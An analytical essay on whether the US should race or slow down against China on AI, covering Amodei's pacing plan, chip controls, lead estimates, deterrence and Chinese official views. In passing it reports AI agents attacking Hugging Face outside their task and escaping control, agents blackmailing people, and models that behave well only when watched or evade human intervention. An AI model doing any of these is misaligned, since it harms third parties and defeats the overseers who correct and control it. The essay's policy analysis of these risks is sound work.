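Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on superintelligence alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for this view in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that huge numbers of copies of it might then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He considered alignment unsolved but probably solvable, though he thought it could easily go wrong during such a rapid jump.

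He argued that a two-year lead would let the leading developer pause during that jump to work on safety, while a two-month lead would leave no time to pause.

Aschenbrenner also thought the lead had to be secure, because AI companies guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal their key algorithms and later their models. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by about 2027 or 2028, and trusted it to make hard decisions more soberly than competing companies would. He thought that once the United States was clearly ahead, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits.

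No such government project exists, and private companies still do the work. Dario Amodei, who runs one of them, has tried to explain how the companies could slow down together and still stay ahead of China.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei used to be sceptical of slowing down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He expected both countries to keep going unless they saw very strong evidence of danger.

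In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he explained why he now wants the industry to slow down. The pause campaigners proposed in 2023 had made little sense to him because researchers could not have used the time well. He wrote that studying alignment in that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly.

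Two developments in the summer of 2026 changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target that had nothing to do with their task. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan starts with placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, much as some supervisors work inside banks. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, so they could check whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own.

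Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing. Amodei doesn't insist on this order. He would let companies keep training new models, but wants enough time for them to make each one safe and for evaluators to confirm it. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

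According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because if they slowed any further, those projects would pull ahead. He worries that the Chinese projects might then take alignment risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they escaped disaster, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

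Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the American lead while using it up. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his forecast that such measures would widen the lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

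On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and give the government a role in pacing the most advanced work. He still rejected a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing that companies could do so safely.

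Amodei's other two reasons depend on his belief that companies can build AI safely, because a superintelligence that nobody controlled would not protect the United States from China or deliver the benefits. He and MIRI therefore disagree more about whether careful engineering can make the risk "very small", as he puts it, than about China.

A week later, on 6 December, he was slightly more open to a joint pause. He still opposed any American pause that did not include China, and he thought China's chances of joining were "very low", but said "we should try". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he considers a different kind of global slowdown more realistic, in which democracies hold China back with export and security controls and the Chinese Communist Party limits its own AI because it sees the technology as a threat to its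 rule.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's part in the plan. Amodei believes that a careful company in the lead can get its rivals to adopt better practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that rivals copy the speed as well as the good practices. He thinks the better practices don't justify the added speed, because Anthropic's own standards are far too low for superintelligence. He also points out that Amodei accepts that a company can influence its rivals from second place.

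### Anthropic's case for chip controls

Amodei's company, Anthropic, had already made the case against China at length in *2028* (2026), a paper released on 14 May. The paper describes two possible versions of that year. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the other, the United States has done neither, and Chinese companies have caught up or taken the lead.

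Anthropic's main fear is automated repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited what they could do. Powerful AI might take over that work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and argues that better AI would make such systems cheaper and let them spread further. It also expects that an army could use a new AI capability within weeks.

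The paper also argues on safety grounds that if Chinese models were level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments would be reluctant to regulate. Opponents of a race describe much the same pressure, but Anthropic wants to relieve it by getting further ahead rather than by agreeing to stop.

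It also doubts that Chinese companies would be as careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. These figures are worrying, but they concern misuse. A model that refuses to help a criminal may still have goals its developers never intended, so the test is little evidence of which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

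Export controls limit China's access to computing power, which Anthropic sees as the country's greatest weakness. It cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that engineers need chips to find those methods, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. Others warn that the controls will encourage China to build its own chip industry, but Beijing's main programmes for that began years before the controls.

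Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with Chinese companies for customers. Its paper is also in some tension with Amodei's later essays. The paper describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line, which would make a temporary lead less important. But Anthropic also expects AI to help build its successors, and if that happened fast enough, a small lead at the right moment could become permanent. The case for urgency depends on this possibility, which is close to the finish line that Anthropic rejects.

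### How long is the lead?

Nobody can measure America's lead over China exactly, because companies keep their best models private for a while and no single test covers everything a model can do, but the estimates are fairly similar. In *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay of 12 November 2026, Dan Wang estimates that American companies are six to nine months ahead and have about seven times as much computing capacity.

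| Date of estimate | Source | Lead in models | American computing power relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | MIRI | About 6 months | Not given |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | At least several months | Not given |
| June 2026 | David Sacks | 6 to 9 months | Not given |
| November 2026 | Hoover Institution | 6 to 9 months | About 7 times |
| What tighter controls might achieve | Anthropic | 12 to 24 months | About 11 times |

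China also seemed to be catching up over the summer. In July Anthropic warned that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly by copying the output of American models, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The next day, Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described the Chinese company Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Wang's later estimate suggests that the US kept its lead, but by much less than the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for.

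The American advantage in chips looks large enough for a longer lead over China than anyone observes today. Scott Alexander suggested in 2025 that ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years. If each further tenfold advantage adds the same amount, a sevenfold advantage should be worth 10 to 20 months, and an elevenfold advantage 12 to 25. The rule is crude, but its estimates are close to Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months.

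Copying and theft could explain much of the difference. If so, Washington would gain only a few months by raising its advantage in chips from sevenfold to elevenfold, and would gain more by stopping Chinese companies from learning from American models. That is harder than stopping a shipment of chips at a port, because a company that sells access to a model necessarily shows customers its output.

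### What do safety rules cost?

Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if there is a race, he wants America to win. He argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety laws would barely affect America's lead. His rule about computing power comes from the same post.

The bills he had in mind would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. He guessed that the testing might cost OpenAI about $25 million, a thousandth of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him to multiply that by ten to allow for staff time and delay, which would raise it to 1 per cent. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1 per cent. With 2 per cent added to its costs, an American company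 that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times larger.

By his own rule, a 2 per cent increase in cost would shorten the lead by three to six days.

Selling chips to China would matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington also allowed direct sales of advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much. By Alexander's rule, that drop from 10 times to twice as much would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. He finds it strange that Sacks and others who warn that safety laws will hand victory to China also want to sell chips to China.

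Some safety rules might lengthen the lead over China. Data centres secure enough to contain a dangerous AI would also keep out Chinese spies, and chips that reported their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander also thinks modest laws now could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident.

This is a good answer to anyone who opposes light regulation because of China, and Amodei likewise thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But the essay's figures date from 2025, when campaigners were asking legislators for much less than they do now. Alexander accepts that stricter rules could one day slow American AI enough to matter.

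By late 2026 that had become an open question. In Larsen and Dean's example of a cap on computing power, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research by a factor of 3.4. By Alexander's rule, that causes a delay of 6 to 13 months, about as much as the whole lead over China. Such a cap may still be worth having, but nobody can defend it on the grounds that the loss is only 1 or 2 per cent.

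### How much delay can a lead buy?

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but that his lead is much too short. Amodei rarely mentions international coordination in his second essay, which Lifland reads as implying that careful choices at home could make the risk very small. Because the project expects the safety research to take many years, it concludes that the United States will probably need an agreement with China.

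A calculation shows why the two sides reach different conclusions. Suppose dangerous AI is a year away at today's pace and the United States is six months ahead of China. If American companies slow to two-thirds of that pace, dangerous AI arrives after 18 months instead of 12, just as China catches up. They gain six months, which uses up their whole lead. To gain more time without falling behind, they need China to slow down too.

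The table shows by how much. The fastest pace China can keep without overtaking, as a share of today's American pace, is (12 + lead) ÷ (12 + delay), with both in months. The 18-month column uses the middle of the range Anthropic hopes for.

| Delay wanted | Fastest Chinese pace, 6-month lead | Fastest Chinese pace, 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 167% |
| 1 year | 75% | 125% |
| 2 years | 50% | 83% |
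| 5 years | 25% | 42% |
| 10 years | 14% | 23% |

Amodei's "extra year or two" looks achievable on these numbers. With today's lead, China would have to work at half to three-quarters of the current American pace. With an 18-month lead, even a two-year delay would require only a modest Chinese slowdown, which chip controls might achieve.

Given today's lead, a delay of five or ten years would require China to slow to a quarter of the current American pace or less and stay there. Chip controls would have to work extremely well for a decade, even as Chinese factories improved and better algorithms reduced the number of chips each project needed. An agreement is a more plausible way to achieve such a large slowdown, though it would have to overcome all the problems of verification.

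Most of the disagreement is therefore about how long alignment will take, which neither side can measure. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help a great deal, though he doesn't claim it would solve the problem, and he offers no calculation for that figure. The AI Futures Project offers none for its "many years" either. Its position is more cautious, because if it is wrong the world waits too long for the benefits of AI, whereas if Amodei is wrong people may lose control of AI. Someone who thinks a long delay would let China win the race in secret would see more risk in waiting.

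They also disagree about how to slow down at home. Amodei would let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects constant disputes over it, because nobody yet has a reliable way to judge whether a model is safe enough. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for research, since an auditor can count chips without having to judge a model's safety.

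### Deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy in March 2025 that relies on neither an American victory nor a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI. In "Superintelligence Strategy" they argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence unopposed. Other countries would have a reason to sabotage the project, because the rival could dominate them if it kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

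Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A threatened country could first spy on a rival's project and secretly sabotage its training runs. It could then attack data centres or their power supplies with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, with missiles. Because each side knows the other can do this, neither has much hope of reaching superintelligence first, and both have a reason to hold back. The three want governments to make the threat clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

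Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and making more chips in the United States. They want America to keep competing, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, whether secret or openly declared, because it would invite the sabotage they describe.

Deterrence appeals to people who distrust Beijing because it requires no promise from either side. Its greatest weakness is that it works only if each government can tell when the other is getting too close to superintelligence. Early-warning systems can detect a nuclear missile launch, but AI research advances in small steps inside company offices. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's recent speed-up, and a Chinese intelligence officer would know much less.

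A government would struggle to time an attack, because it might start a war over an ordinary product if it acted too early, or miss decisive research that took only a few weeks if it waited for proof. Stronger American secrecy, which Aschenbrenner wanted, would make the timing harder to judge. Companies could also spread their work over many sites or move it underground, and stolen copies of a model would survive an attack on the data centre that trained it.

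Supporters can answer that nuclear deterrence also involved a great deal of uncertainty, and that the threat of sabotage can deter a country even if it isn't sure the sabotage would happen. The two governments could make the threat more reliable by agreeing on warning signs and letting each other inspect large data centres. But those steps would bring them close to the kind of agreement that deterrence was supposed to replace.

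Deterrence is also a problem for Amodei's plan, because a long lead gives the United States more time for safety only if China tolerates it. If tighter export controls gave the United States an unbeatable lead, Beijing might see a last chance to act. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects if they thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

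### What would have to be true?

Amodei's plan can work if alignment needs about as much extra time as the American lead provides. That lead is now six to nine months, and tighter controls might stretch it to one to two years by 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to be automated well before then, so the controls would have to work quickly. American companies would also have to use the lead for safety instead of keeping it as a commercial advantage, which is why Amodei wants a law.

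If alignment takes five or ten years, no lead anyone has proposed is long enough. The United States then has to choose between an agreement that might fail and a superintelligence it has not learned to control. The AI Futures Project is right to prefer the agreement if inspections work well enough and a Chinese victory would be less disastrous than losing control.

To combine these judgements using invented numbers, suppose that staying ahead would leave a 20 per cent risk of losing control. An agreement that allowed many years of research would reduce that risk to 5 per cent but add a 25 per cent chance that China cheats and wins. The agreement is then worthwhile if a Chinese victory would be less than 60 per cent as bad as losing control, because it lowers the risk of losing control by 15 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 25. Someone who considers the two equally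 bad should sign only if the agreement adds less than 15 points to the chance of a Chinese victory.

Anthropic's account of automated repression is a serious reason to consider a Chinese victory very dangerous. Bauschard accepts that China could be dangerous but thinks Amodei asserts how great the danger is more than he demonstrates it. A country might lead in one kind of AI and lag in another, and its drones would still need minerals, factories, engineers and trained soldiers. A lead that lasted only until the next American model would not let China dominate anyone.

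Bauschard also asks why an AI that might escape American control would obey China. That is slightly unfair to Amodei, who does warn that Chinese projects might lose control of theirs. But the question links two estimates that people often make separately, how hard alignment is and how much it matters which country finishes first. China can use a superintelligence to rule other countries only if it can control it. The harder alignment is, the less likely China is to have that control, and the less it matters who wins. People who fear a Chinese victory above all therefore have to believe that alignment is fairly easy, at least for a government that is rushing. If it is that easy, the United States may be able to solve it while it is still ahead.

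## Would China agree to stop or slow down?

On 8 December 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to slow AI development with other countries. Dario Amodei had just spoken of a "truly global, verifiable pause", as The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reported. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no. She called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026* (2026). She added that China supports cooperation on AI safety at the UN and other multilateral bodies.

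Mao Ning's reply is the closest any Chinese official has come to answering the question in public, but it is vague enough to support almost any reading. Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026) presented it as agreement that AI must stay safe and under control. A sceptic could point out that she never mentioned slowing down, although the reporter had asked about it directly.

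Another answer Mao Ning gave that day shows how China can support a goal without accepting limits. When a reporter brought up the treaty banning nuclear weapons, she said China shared its ultimate aim of destroying them all, but wanted disarmament to proceed step by step, with "undiminished security for all". China has never joined the treaty, and it could treat a ban on superintelligence the same way for decades.

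### Officials and the Party press

The ministry had sounded much harsher in September. Two days after Amodei's first essay, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). An American reader could easily think he was dismissing the warnings about superintelligence.

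The Chinese version gives a different impression. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, the reporter had asked about American companies that call China's AI a threat to the United States, and Guo criticised people who spread "threat narratives". He was rejecting the claim that China is dangerous, and he didn't say whether AI is dangerous. China's commerce ministry also responded to the essay. In Stan's summary, Beijing called Amodei's plan a Cold War script.

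The questions may explain much of the difference in tone. In September the ministry was responding to a man who wanted to deny China chips, and in December to a question about a slowdown that would bind both countries. Beijing may therefore object less to slowing down than to doing so on American terms. But these are two short replies by different spokespeople, and Trump and Xi had met twice in between.

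At the World AI Conference in July, Xi asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions. He is the most senior Chinese official to raise these questions, but he did not announce a policy. In November, academics who quoted him in Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper, mentioned the risk of losing control but wrote mostly about helping poorer countries use AI.

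The head of the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence service, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, quote him writing about "AI security risks". Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, so he could have meant AI that escapes control, foreign hackers, or threats to the Party. A minister's article deserves more attention than a newspaper editorial, but this one doesn't show that he wants to slow Chinese AI down.

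The strongest official warning appeared in mid-November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. It said that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very rapid improvement, and might threaten human survival. A shorter piece on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November repeated the warning and added that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control.

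*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article does not call for a slowdown. The shorter piece puts the warning at the end of a list of dangers that includes faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The writers conclude that no country can handle such risks alone, which is an argument for international cooperation, but they don't ask anyone to stop building.

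Party journals have also published the opposite view. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party journal, that AI is a tool of production, not "digital life" or a second kind of mind. Yang argued that people who treat it as more than a tool may misjudge national strategy. An official who believed this would see little reason to negotiate over superintelligence. The Party press printed both views within six months and has not settled the question.

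### The charge that a slowdown protects American companies

In *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (18 September 2026), reporters at the state-run Global Times accepted that AI raises legitimate safety concerns but concluded that the American executives' real aim was to keep dominating the market.

They pointed out that Amodei's essay came out the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. They also noted that Anthropic had signed deals for computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years, and had not slowed its own work, and that OpenAI had released a new model that same month. Liu Dian of Fudan University made much the same argument about regulatory capture as David Sacks, whom the reporters also quoted.

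These facts give Chinese officials a reason to be wary, whether or not the executives are sincere. The Chinese analysts complained mainly that Amodei asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay. To them this looked like an attempt to use safety as a tool of foreign policy.

The Chinese press has told its readers about the danger. On 10 September the Global Times relayed an American report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Eight days later the same newspaper attacked the proposed remedy. A Chinese official could accept the warning and reject Amodei's plan without contradiction, much as many American campaigners do.

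### What Chinese laboratories say they are building

Many American companies expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) through recursive self-improvement in software. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian finds that many leading Chinese researchers expect to need something more physical. Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), describes a loop. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world. They then give it hands and feet, so that it can predict what its actions will do and try them. They train the model on the results, and the loop begins again.

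Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua University, describes three stages on the way to AGI: language models interact with people, then AI agents interact with a virtual world, and finally robots interact with the physical world. This path would take much longer than one that relied only on software, because robots must be built and must learn from real events.

Chinese organisations disagree about the route, and several are already automating their own research.

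| Organisation | What it says or does |
|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Puts coding agents at the centre, invests in AI for the physical world, and wants its next model to be "fully self-training" |
| DeepSeek | Has bet on mathematics and code, on natural language, and on combining text with images and other data |
| Alibaba | Its chief executive expects AI to learn from the physical world until it surpasses what its training data could teach it |
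| MiniMax | Said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 per cent of its new code |
| Tencent | Invests in models of how the world responds to actions; its chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" |
| Shanghai Innovation Institute | Reported that its system designed over 100 new neural networks in two days, and that records of its work feed back into training |

The statements by Zhipu and Tencent about self-improvement, reported by jacquesthibs, date from the autumn of 2026. The Shanghai institute and MiniMax didn't use the term when they announced their results. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Companies automate programming because it saves money, whatever they believe about AGI, and Chinese researchers gain little by describing the work in Silicon Valley's terms.

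This makes Chinese intentions hard to judge from speeches. A hawk can fairly say that China may be closer to automated AI research than its officials' language implies. An agreement that banned "recursive self-improvement" could also miss the same work under another name, so its drafters would have to define the banned work by what the machines do, such as designing or training their successors.

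### Human-level AI, but not superintelligence?

Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning the government is interested in AGI but has not organised its policy around it. The five-year plan of March 2026 lists exploring ways to AGI as a research task, separate from building large general-purpose models. But AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government's targets for the year mostly concern using AI in the economy. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, takes the same practical view.

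Qian also suspects that the shortage of chips has influenced the theory. Chinese companies would be at a serious disadvantage if AGI depended mainly on computing power. If it depends instead on robots and experience of the physical world, China's factories become an advantage, and the longer wait for AGI gives its chipmakers time to improve. American companies, which have plenty of chips, have a similar incentive to believe that chips will decide the outcome.

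Chinese companies may be going further than the government. jacquesthibs has the impression that they are becoming convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence, and suspects that this shapes how they think about the risks. Their plans fit this impression fairly well, since most describe a machine that can learn and act like a person. Alibaba's chief executive seems to be an exception. Executives also have reasons to promote their companies' shares and echo government priorities, so their public statements are only a rough guide to what they expect.

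Doubt about superintelligence could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. A government that doesn't expect anyone to build superintelligence gives up little by promising not to. But MIRI's draft would also require foreign inspectors, a ban on research, and limits on the ordinary AI that its manufacturers want, and such a government has no reason to accept these. It might sign something like the Statement on Superintelligence but refuse everything needed to enforce it.

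Convincing Beijing that superintelligence is possible could also backfire. Leaders who believed it could be built, but not that it might be uncontrollable, would have a reason to race. The policy writer Dean Ball has said "thank god" that China's government does not seem convinced of AGI, because a country that comes to the idea late may do something dangerous to catch up.

### Scientists who warn of losing control

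Chinese scientists have warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years. Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zeng Yi have all signed warnings of human extinction or called for a ban on superintelligence. Some other Chinese researchers worry about AI that copies itself, just as Western scientists do, according to Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. When People's Daily interviewed Zeng in January 2026, its commentator began by contrasting the public's enthusiasm for AGI with its attitude to superintelligence.

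Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, gave one of the clearest recent warnings. At a conference on 20 November, he argued that an AI agent can be dangerous without being conscious, Guangming Online reported. He said that if training gives more weight to the agent's goal than to its constraints, the agent will treat human intervention as an obstacle and may try to evade or resist it. He blamed reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for results and may give too little attention to how it gets them. His examples included OpenAI's escaped agents and experiments in which AI agents blackmailed people.

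Fang proposed four rules, under which an AI may plan but not rewrite its final goals, improve itself but not approve its own changes, use resources but not set up a loop that keeps acquiring more, and use tools but not extend its own permissions. The rule on self-improvement resembles Amodei's proposal to limit how fast AI can build its successors without human involvement, and the two countries could perhaps agree on something like it. That would not satisfy MIRI, because people might approve changes they could not understand.

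Others accept the danger but dislike talk of a pause. In November, Fan Yaolin, of a research centre under China's industry ministry, wrote in Guangming Daily that people who chase higher AI test scores and people who call for a pause both make the mistake of arguing about how capable AI should become, and how quickly, before asking whether people can observe what a system does, trace a failure to its cause, and constrain the system. Fan also rejects building AGI first and adding safeguards later, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being watched.

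Fan's standard, if taken seriously, could lead to a halt, because it implies that nobody should deploy a very capable system until someone can constrain it. But Fan applies it to systems that enter society, whereas MIRI fears what a superintelligence might do before its developers release it.

Chinese scientists have access to the country's leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI at a meeting chaired by Xi, and some of the ideas in the latest five-year plan closely follow what scientists had been saying in public. Zheng is interested in building AGI, however, so his briefing shows only that scientists have this access, which researchers who want investment can use as easily as those who want limits.

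### What Beijing would want

China's official position is that AI governance belongs at the UN. Xi has called for a governance framework with developing countries. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) described China as building a rival governance body while betting on open models. The *Qiushi* website complains that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large AI models, while most developing countries have little say over the rules.

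The veto in MIRI's draft would give Beijing equal standing with Washington, which Beijing would surely value. But this would come at the expense of the developing countries China claims to speak for. China often praises the UN while making its own bargains with Washington. China's insistence on multilateral talks is probably not the hardest obstacle to an agreement, though it could become a convenient way to delay one.

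In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If both countries slowed down by the same proportion, the United States would stay ahead. A complete halt has the same problem, because the United States would keep its better models and several times as many chips to run them on. Beijing might see a promise to share alignment research as poor compensation for remaining behind.

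The AI Futures Project's plan suits China better because Chinese companies could catch up under it. For the same reason, it would be much harder to get accepted in Washington, where even people who want to slow down talk about keeping the US lead.

Beijing would also want relief from American chip controls. On 3 December, when a reporter asked about Nvidia chips that had reached China despite the controls, Mao Ning replied only that China's position on them "is consistent" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2026*, 2026). Yang was franker in the June *Hongqi Wengao* article, naming China's dependence on others for the best training chips as a main weakness, along with foreign control of the most widely used AI software and too few researchers in basic science.

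### Chips as leverage

Goldstein and Salib would use that weakness. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, or deliberately hold it back, most obviously through chips. The aim is to make China prefer a deal in which both sides slow down, a bargain they call "trading throttling for pacing."

It differs from Amodei's plan in what happens if China agrees. Chip controls give China no reason to slow down if they stay in place whatever it does. To use them as leverage, Washington has to be willing to lift them, but the chips China would then get would shorten the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

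Washington has also been inconsistent about using this leverage. In December 2025 Trump said that his administration would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which Joe Biden's former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the sale by arguing that AI progress had levelled off, a claim that the events of 2026 have made outdated. But the case for strict controls still depends, as the paper argued, on how soon superintelligence might arrive. If it might arrive soon, each shipment also weakens the position of future US negotiators, because they can't threaten to withhold chips that China already has.

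Critics object that pressure confirms Chinese officials' suspicions. When Amodei called for both a slowdown and chip controls, the Chinese analysts who read him concluded that safety was a pretext. The day after Amodei's essay came out, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". An official in Beijing who heard both men could reasonably expect Washington to accept any Chinese concession and keep racing. Pressure may also strengthen those in China who want to do without American technology. Yang argues that external pressure often stimulates innovation, and wants China to respond by building an AI industry that foreigners can't control.

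An example with invented numbers shows when a threat would work. Suppose Beijing values coming first at 1, permanent second place at 0.4, and a catastrophe at 0. It thinks racing gives it a 30 per cent chance of coming first, a 50 per cent chance of coming second, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Washington offers an agreement that would prevent a catastrophe but leave China second.

| What changes | Value of racing | Value of the agreement | Beijing's choice |
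|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | Race |
| Throttling cuts its chance of coming first to 10%, and second place becomes likelier | 0.38 | 0.40 | Sign |
| The same throttling also makes Beijing doubt that Washington will keep its word | 0.38 | 0.30 | Race |
| Washington offers chips and a chance to catch up | 0.50 | 0.60 | Sign |
| Beijing comes to see a 50% chance of catastrophe | 0.31 | 0.40 | Sign |

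The threat barely works in the second row, and it fails in the third because it makes the promise less believable. Goldstein and Salib therefore need China to believe that the United States will throttle if there is no deal and will stop if there is one. The second belief is probably harder to create. Inspections that showed China what American companies were doing would help, as would lifting some controls early in return for a first Chinese step.

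### Frightening China

In the last row, Beijing signs without a threat or a better offer because it has changed its mind about the danger. With these numbers, it would sign once it put the risk of catastrophe above 36 per cent. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, thinks the two things missing from the safety debate are making China "properly scared" and making American sceptics scared.

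Smith's account of September's alarm in the United States shows that public opinion can change quickly but is hard to change deliberately. Researchers had been resigning over safety and giving alarming estimates for years. Then Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, his post drew 170 million views, and politicians took up the cause within days. Smith isn't sure why this warning succeeded when similar ones had not. He suggests the reason may have been the attack on Hugging Face, a famous mathematical problem that AI had just solved, or a growing awareness of how capable AI had become. Campaigners who wanted to repeat the effect in Beijing would therefore not know what to copy.

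Americans may also be the wrong people to persuade Chinese officials. Most of the evidence comes from American companies, which the Global Times has accused of using safety to protect their profits. A Chinese official is more likely to believe Fang, who draws on the same incidents but has no financial stake in those companies. American evaluators could give Chinese scientists enough detail to check the incidents themselves, though some of that detail might also help Chinese companies build more capable AI.

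### Has anyone made an offer?

Opponents of a race answer that nobody can know whether China would refuse, because the United States has never made a serious offer. In July 2025 RealClearWire's opinion piece *The AI Deal of the Century?* called preventing a race to superintelligence with China the most important opportunity Trump had not yet seized. By December 2026 the American and Chinese presidents had talked about "joint guardrails", but the most direct public question about a slowdown had still come from a journalist.

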